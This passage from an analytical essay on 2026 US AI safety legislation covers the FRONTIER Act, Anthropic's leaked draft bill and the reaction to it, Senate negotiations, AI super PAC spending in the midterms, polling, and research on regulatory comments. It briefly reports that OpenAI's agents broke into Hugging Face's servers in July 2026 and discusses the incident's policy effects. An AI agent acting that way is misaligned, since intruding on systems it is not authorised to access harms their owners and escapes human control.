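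The draft satisfied hardly anyone. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". The Washington Examiner also reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Companies had asked for preemption for more than a year, but apparently didn't want it if it lasted only three years and came in exchange for audits.

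The draft also threatened the copyright industries. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data, which creators had secured in 2024.

LawAI, a research institute, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Holding out for these changes seems right, since a state gives up more by accepting a weak federal standard than by waiting for a better one.

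On 23 July the same six members who had released the draft introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties: model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. These duties would increase with the developer's size. The bill would also set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, so states could not impose stricter requirements on those subjects.

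It can be hard to say whether a federal bill is stricter than a state law. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) explains that under one federal bill, developers would give the federal regulator unredacted assessments, but the public could not obtain them through freedom of information requests. In Illinois, developers must publish their audits but may redact even the copy that officials see. The federal regulator would therefore learn more than Illinois's officials, but the public might learn less.

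### What Anthropic's draft would have done

Anthropic published its own proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. Reuters reported that the company wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Amodei's main complaint in an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to some congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, using the sponsors' announcement and the accounts in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

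| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, leaked in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors** | Independent, with standards or licensing | Register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves; the developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| **Power to block a model** | None listed in the announcement; no bar on states or courts suspending a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court; no other agency or official may suspend a model |
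| **Harm threshold** | "Catastrophic risk", with no figure in the announcement | To block a model: foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
| **State laws overridden** | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and risk reporting | Much the same, plus any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| **State laws kept** | Child safety and some others | Child safety, civil rights, whistleblowing and existing liability |

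Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim, who disliked the draft, praised its rules on companies' security and its attention to models that escape containment or automate AI research. The draft would have required an evaluator who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

### The criticism and Anthropic's defence

Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His concern is serious because, as in Massachusetts, evaluators would depend on very few customers.

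The rules on blocking a model drew the angriest response. Under the draft, a court would have decided every question without giving any weight to the opinion of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also worked on SB 1047, objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. This one-sided instruction would make a cautious judge more likely to refuse to block a model, even though judges would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove a danger to win.

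Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law, because it took the power to do so away from state legislatures and courts. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the Commerce Department could never have updated the standards for evaluators or for safe models, and that states could not have filled the gap, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

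Anthropic first defended the draft without reservation, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, was more apologetic. He said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only with a very strong federal standard. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

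On blocking, Cimino said the government needed to act fast in an emergency, but such a large power needed safeguards against abuse. He compared the draft with the rules on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under those rules a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, which is close to stopping the danger first and arguing later. If so, Cimino's example supports a faster procedure than the one critics found in his draft.

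Cimino also said that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls intact. This is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's description of it as barring every other agency and official from suspending a model. The company may have intended to preserve those powers but written a draft that restricted them.

He defended the harm threshold by saying that its figures came from California law. They did, but SB 53 uses similar figures to define the risks a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene. A high threshold does little harm when it only determines what companies must plan for, because a company that prepares for a disaster killing 50 people will usually reduce the risk of smaller ones too. When the same threshold determines whether the government can block a model, it could leave the government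 unable to stop one that was likely to kill 40 people.

### Did Anthropic change its position when its own risks changed?

By October 2026 Anthropic had much more to fear from federal officials than when it opposed the moratorium. Early that year it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A judge found both measures likely unlawful and blocked them, Faegre Drinker reported.

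The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a disputed vulnerability. In practice, according to LawAI, this forced the company to withdraw all public access to the model. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could suddenly remove a company's main product.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both concluded that the draft put protecting Anthropic from the government ahead of public safety. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, and so is a July report that Anthropic objected to a Senate plan that would have given the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The report, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, summarises the newsletter Punchbowl.

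But Anthropic had disliked this kind of power before it had any dispute with the Trump administration. In its 2024 letters on SB 1047, it objected to state enforcement before any harm occurred. In its 2026 draft, it accepted that a government could sometimes block a model, which it had not proposed in 2024. So the change in its circumstances may have strengthened its reluctance but did not create it.

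Anthropic's positions on preemption are harder to reconcile. In 2025 it opposed a ban on state AI laws that put no federal rules in their place, and in 2026 it proposed a federal ceiling on state laws. These positions are consistent if the ceiling comes with strong federal rules. But Anthropic was also publicly supporting the Massachusetts plan for independent evaluations, and the federal draft would have replaced state rules on third-party evaluation with checks by evaluators who certified themselves. Anthropic therefore had little reason to offer Congress a text that would cancel the Massachusetts plan.

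In a long post on X in early December, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in full in Chinese, Amodei blamed carelessness and took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had made the text look like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the text because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices, not a serious attempt to pass a law. By contrast, he said, he had spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047 and had written several alternative versions himself.

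This may well be true, but it is not entirely reassuring. The company's first statement in October defended the text as policy Congress should enact. Legislators who received the text could not have known that the company's chief executive had never looked at it.

Amodei also argued that court review can be stricter than it sounds. He wrote that an agency that can block any model for any reason never has to develop a careful procedure and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify its decisions in court has to develop one. The argument is plausible, particularly after the dispute over Fable, and a rule that lets officials punish a company they dislike does little for safety. But the argument supports some kind of court review, not the specific instructions that Calvin criticised.

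Anthropic's record suggests that a company can be consistent about some safety provisions and unreliable on others. It has supported published safety plans in California, audits in Illinois, evaluations in Massachusetts and, according to the Punchbowl report, public disclosure of risks in the Senate talks. It has resisted giving officials unrestricted discretion to block a model. Its support for a law in one place would therefore have given legislators little basis for predicting whether it would accept a blocking power elsewhere or protect the state laws it had praised.

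OpenAI wanted federal protection from state laws in 2025, but by July 2026 it was encouraging states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt. It still wanted a single national standard, and after the moratorium failed, it may have seen state laws as the faster way to get one.

### The Senate talks and the position in December 2026

The Senate negotiations are the best evidence that one company's disagreement affected a federal bill. Punchbowl's sources said that Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to agreeing on a bill in July until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. But the sources were anonymous, and senators who disagree with each other may find it convenient to blame a company.

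Anthropic did not get the blocking power removed. In September the Senate draft still included it, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then the senators also disagreed among themselves. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). At the end of the month, it was unclear whether the group could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

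The FRONTIER Act was also stalled. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

Amodei has meanwhile moved towards supporting a federal floor. In his December post, he said that preemption should mainly set a minimum standard. This could allow the Massachusetts evaluations to survive. He also said that Anthropic would support bills or try to amend them according to five principles: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and holding back models on safety grounds. He added that Anthropic had helped to advance bills stronger than SB 53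 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana.

His change came after weeks of criticism and an election that made stricter federal rules more likely, so it could be a hedge of the kind Meckling described. Critics can also cite it against the company as a public commitment when the next bill appears. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

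Amodei thinks other large companies' positions have limited what legislatures can pass. He wrote that SB 1047 was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that legislators had to weaken SB 53 to get a second company besides Anthropic to be neutral. He took part in both negotiations, so his account deserves some weight, though it also justifies his company's willingness to compromise. New York's RAISE Act partly fits his view, because the legislature passed it without a major developer's support and the governor then replaced most of it.

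If Amodei is right, a federal floor will be difficult to pass. Most large companies want preemption because it would give them one set of rules. A floor would add federal duties without removing the state ones, so these companies would have little reason to stay neutral unless they expected the states to impose something worse. President Trump has also asked Congress to override state laws, and he can veto a bill that preserves them.

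## Did voters, incidents or party control decide these outcomes instead?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, so the next attempt to override state AI laws will face a different majority whatever Anthropic and OpenAI want. Public opinion, election money, AI incidents and the preferences of individual politicians could all have produced outcomes that seem to result from divisions among technology companies. Of these, the preferences of individual governors best explain the state laws, and the incidents of 2026 explain the least because most of the laws predate them.

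### What the polls measured

Polls of Californians on SB 1047 gave different results depending on who ran them. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled the state three times in the summer of 2024 and found support rising from 59% in July to 70% in late August. The institute told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave California.

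The Chamber's wording was more misleading, since the final bill created no such agency and did not cover small start-ups. But the institute's question did not mention cost, and most people will favour a safety test if they aren't told what it costs. Most voters had probably not heard of the bill before the pollsters described it, and Newsom could have cited a poll to defend either signing or vetoing it.

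Later polls mostly concern AI in general. In a Blue Rose Research poll (2026), 36% of people completely or somewhat trusted the statement by government and technology industry leaders that AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, while 56% distrusted it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Neither result is much evidence of what people think about audits or incident reports, since somebody who dislikes a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion on whether its owner should test AI models for biological weapons risks.

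In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many were thinking about safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, note that higher percentages cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. Their organisation campaigns for AI regulation, which makes their caution about AI's effect on the results more convincing.

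Public opinion probably explains the large majorities in state legislatures better than a split among developers does. California's Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously in May 2024, before any major developer had supported it. But public opinion cannot explain Newsom's veto four months later. It also cannot explain why an audit requirement failed in California in 2025 and passed in Illinois the next year, since voters in the two states probably did not disagree much about auditors.

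### The two election networks

The industry's division is easiest to measure in campaign spending, because super PACs have to report it. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman are also among its largest donors.

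Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The non-profit opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate national safeguards.

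Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paid for the advertisements directly, though people often describe the contest as one between the two companies. Brockman gave personal money. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei, however, personally gave Public First $1 million. A restriction like Anthropic's matters less than it appears to, because a gift that covers a network's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Not all of OpenAI's staff sided with Brockman, and Gage lists some of them among the donors to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First.

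Estimates of the money vary with what they include. Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a tracker that found all AI-focused PACs had raised only $107 million by August. The larger figure may include affiliates that do not report to federal election authorities.

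Gage puts spending in federal races at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want fewer rules and $44.4 million from groups that want more. The groups favouring regulation therefore spent about $1.60 for every dollar their opponents spent, contrary to the common picture of a rich industry outspending a few worried campaigners. However, the larger total includes groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors as well as people from the AI industry.

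These totals also leave out state races, which Jenkins reports the PACs had begun to enter. State legislators usually need far less money to win than members of Congress, so a modest sum in a state race could have more effect on a future bill like SB 53.

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores seemed to welcome the attention. "I appreciate that they're being so direct," he said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

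The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, by Sledge's count. That was more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan reports slightly more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) reports $19 million for him, apparently because it counts more of the groups that supported him.

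Bores lost even though supporters of AI regulation spent more on the race than its opponents did. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote without large spending from any AI company. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the opponents of regulation defeated Bores without electing someone who disagreed with him on AI.

Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, thought the campaign had backfired. He is quoted on the website of the campaign group Encode as suggesting that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, since Lasher wants a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fortune that Public First had also missed its goal of winning bragging rights. Both assessments seem right, and it is hard to see what either network gained from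 its spending.

The primary took place six months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so its result cannot have affected that law, but the threat of spending could have. Leading the Future had named Bores as its target by November 2025, a month before Hochul proposed replacing his bill with California's text. That threat explains events in New York slightly better than a split among developers does, because no major developer had endorsed the version that legislators passed. The evidence is only circumstantial, since Hochul was not the target and her office denied that donations had influenced her.

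The threat of PAC spending did not deter lawmakers in Illinois. In March, Fortune (2026) reported mixed results there for PACs backed by technology companies. Crypto PACs spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported regulating AI and cryptocurrency, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, but he won. Two months later, while Leading the Future was still campaigning against Bores, the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it.

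### What happened in November

Both networks had backed mostly winners before the general election. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, and two were still awaiting theirs, according to CNBC. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

These win records are not very informative, because a PAC can improve its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted 171 contests in which crypto or AI super PACs spent money. The outcome was never really in doubt in 105 of them, and only 44 were competitive. AI groups were particularly cautious in the autumn. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

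White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported the morning after the vote that the side supported by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result. Much of that money came from crypto companies, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three. The most expensive of these was the South Carolina Senate race, where its groups spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, depending on the source.

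Gage also names the winners and losers that Public First supported. Sorting both networks' candidates by party gives a fairly clear result.

| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| **Public First** | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| **Both networks** | 5 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

Predicting from the candidates' parties alone would have got 12 of these 13 results right, compared with 8 for predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. In Florida's 25th district, the networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won. The sample is small and leaves out most of the safe seats. Some of the money also went into primaries, so these results are an even weaker test of what the spending achieved.

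Two smaller groups that attack candidates friendly to the AI industry did better. All 11 of their targets lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and the national swing cannot explain his defeat.

Newsweek emphasises that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring rapid AI adoption. That could be evidence that AI affected the results only if such records were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

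Neither network admitted defeat. Leading the Future said it was committed to several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares", and it still had just over $20 million. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results support Altman, at least on spending in general elections. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that most people did not vote on the basis of AI, but that their votes will determine what happens to it.

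Scott Wiener, who wrote the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's support.

### Did the 2026 incidents change anyone's position?

Several of the important decisions came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in could not have caused them. It does look like the kind of event that makes legislators act, because it was a real example of something that safety laws had treated mainly as a future risk.

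| Date in 2026 | Decision | Could the July break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | OpenAI endorses SB 315, and Illinois legislators pass it | No |
| **4 June** | A draft House bill includes audits of frontier developers | No |
| **16 June** | The European Parliament keeps the duties on models | No |
| **23–24 July** | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act; the Massachusetts Senate votes for outside evaluations | Possibly, but the House draft already had audits |
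| **August** | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Probably |
| **18–19 August** | OpenAI asks Massachusetts to replace its evaluations with Illinois's audit | It points the other way |
| **24 August onwards** | The EU's AI Office sends formal requests for information | Partly |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had passed in 2025, so the break-in cannot explain them either.

The best evidence that the incident mattered is that OpenAI asked California for a stronger version of SB 53 in August, within weeks of the break-in. The company had taken no clear public position on SB 53 in 2025. A split in the industry does not explain this change, since Anthropic had supported the law for almost a year without OpenAI following. But OpenAI had already moved towards state regulation in Illinois in May, so the incident may have affected the timing and details of the request more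 than its direction.

OpenAI's two letters to Massachusetts asked for less regulation in the same month that the company asked California for more, which makes it difficult to argue that the incident persuaded it to support strict regulation in general. Outside evaluators with access to a company's most capable models would also have been more relevant to the break-in than an audit of whether the company follows its own rules. A company that had simply become more worried about its agents would have had some reason to want those evaluators.

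Incidents explain the EU's enforcement much better. The AI Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the two companies' disclosures and had nothing to do with their political disagreements.

The break-in also seems to have had little effect on the campaign. Newsweek lists data centres, President Trump's approval, affordability and corruption as the most discussed subjects. An attack by one company's software on another company's servers is much harder for voters to picture than a data centre they can see from the road.

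### Do comments and lobbying change the text?

Companies also try to change rules by sending evidence to officials. If this works, a company's position might matter less than the quality of its case. Most research on this concerns rules written by US federal agencies, because the agencies publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and have to consider them. No comparable record exists for bills that legislators negotiate in private.

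In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied responses to 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. They removed very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited and compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

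Companies cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of companies but did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments while their associations supply the legal ones. Associations similarly wrote many of the detailed objections in California in 2024 and 2025.

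The study measures what commenters submitted to officials, not whether officials changed anything. It is therefore weak evidence against industry influence, especially since companies have other ways to reach officials, and a company with a good lobbyist may not bother to cite sources in its comments.

Research on the effect of comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues describe work by Susan Yackee and others which found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. However, computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what people ask for and what the rules contain. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love argues that agencies often mention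 comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to defend the rule in court later.

Love's result is a reason for caution about the timing test. An official repeating a company's argument, or even citing the company by name, is poor evidence that the company changed the rule. The evidence is stronger when the wording itself changed, as with the reasonable care clause in SB 1047.

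The available evidence explains the Commerce Department's 2024 advice on open-weight models better than the industry split does. The department based its advice on how little anyone could measure, which was not either side's main argument. But the evidence explains California's removal of audits in 2025 very poorly, because the state's own experts had supported independent assessment.

### Party control and individual politicians

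Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their safety laws. The same companies lobbied nationally, so the division between them cannot explain why these states acted first. Party control and the presence of many AI companies in California explain that better.

Party is a poor guide to what individual politicians do about AI safety. Prominent Democrats opposed SB 1047, and Republicans helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 for sceptics of AI to 5 for its strongest supporters. The parties' average scores were close on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

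Individual governors explain more. Newsom and Hochul signed weaker bills after negotiations that involved their offices, whereas Pritzker signed the bill as his legislature passed it. OpenAI's position also fits these outcomes, since it supported only the Illinois bill. In New York, the governor is the better explanation, because no major developer had endorsed the bill that Hochul weakened. In Illinois, the governor's influence is harder to separate from the effect of OpenAI's support.

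Political ambition alone doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed a strict bill and Pritzker signed a law with audits. Commentators often mention both governors as possible presidential candidates, and a candidate might want either donations from technology companies or a reputation for standing up to them. The companies' location is a better explanation, since most of them are far from Illinois.

SB 1047 failed and SB 53 succeeded under the same governor, sponsor and majority party, so the governor's general attitude cannot explain the difference. SB 53 differed in that it required much less of developers and had the support of Newsom's own experts. Governors also cannot explain changes that legislators made before a bill reached them, such as the August 2024 amendments that followed Anthropic's letter. Those amendments are the clearest effect of a developer breaking with the rest of the industry.

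Sponsors and committees had less power than governors, but they often decided which provisions were open to negotiation. Companies had audit requirements to disagree about only because lawmakers were determined to include them. A single committee added them to California's SB 53, and Mary Edly-Allen put them into a dormant Illinois bill.

The same applies to Congress from January 2027. Ted Cruz, who led the moratorium effort, will be in the minority, and Maria Cantwell would normally be next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. He is probably right about what Democrats will propose, but they would have only 56 senators on his highest estimate, most bills need 60, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. A Democratic majority can block a bare ban on state laws alone, but it would need Republican votes to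 pass a federal audit requirement.
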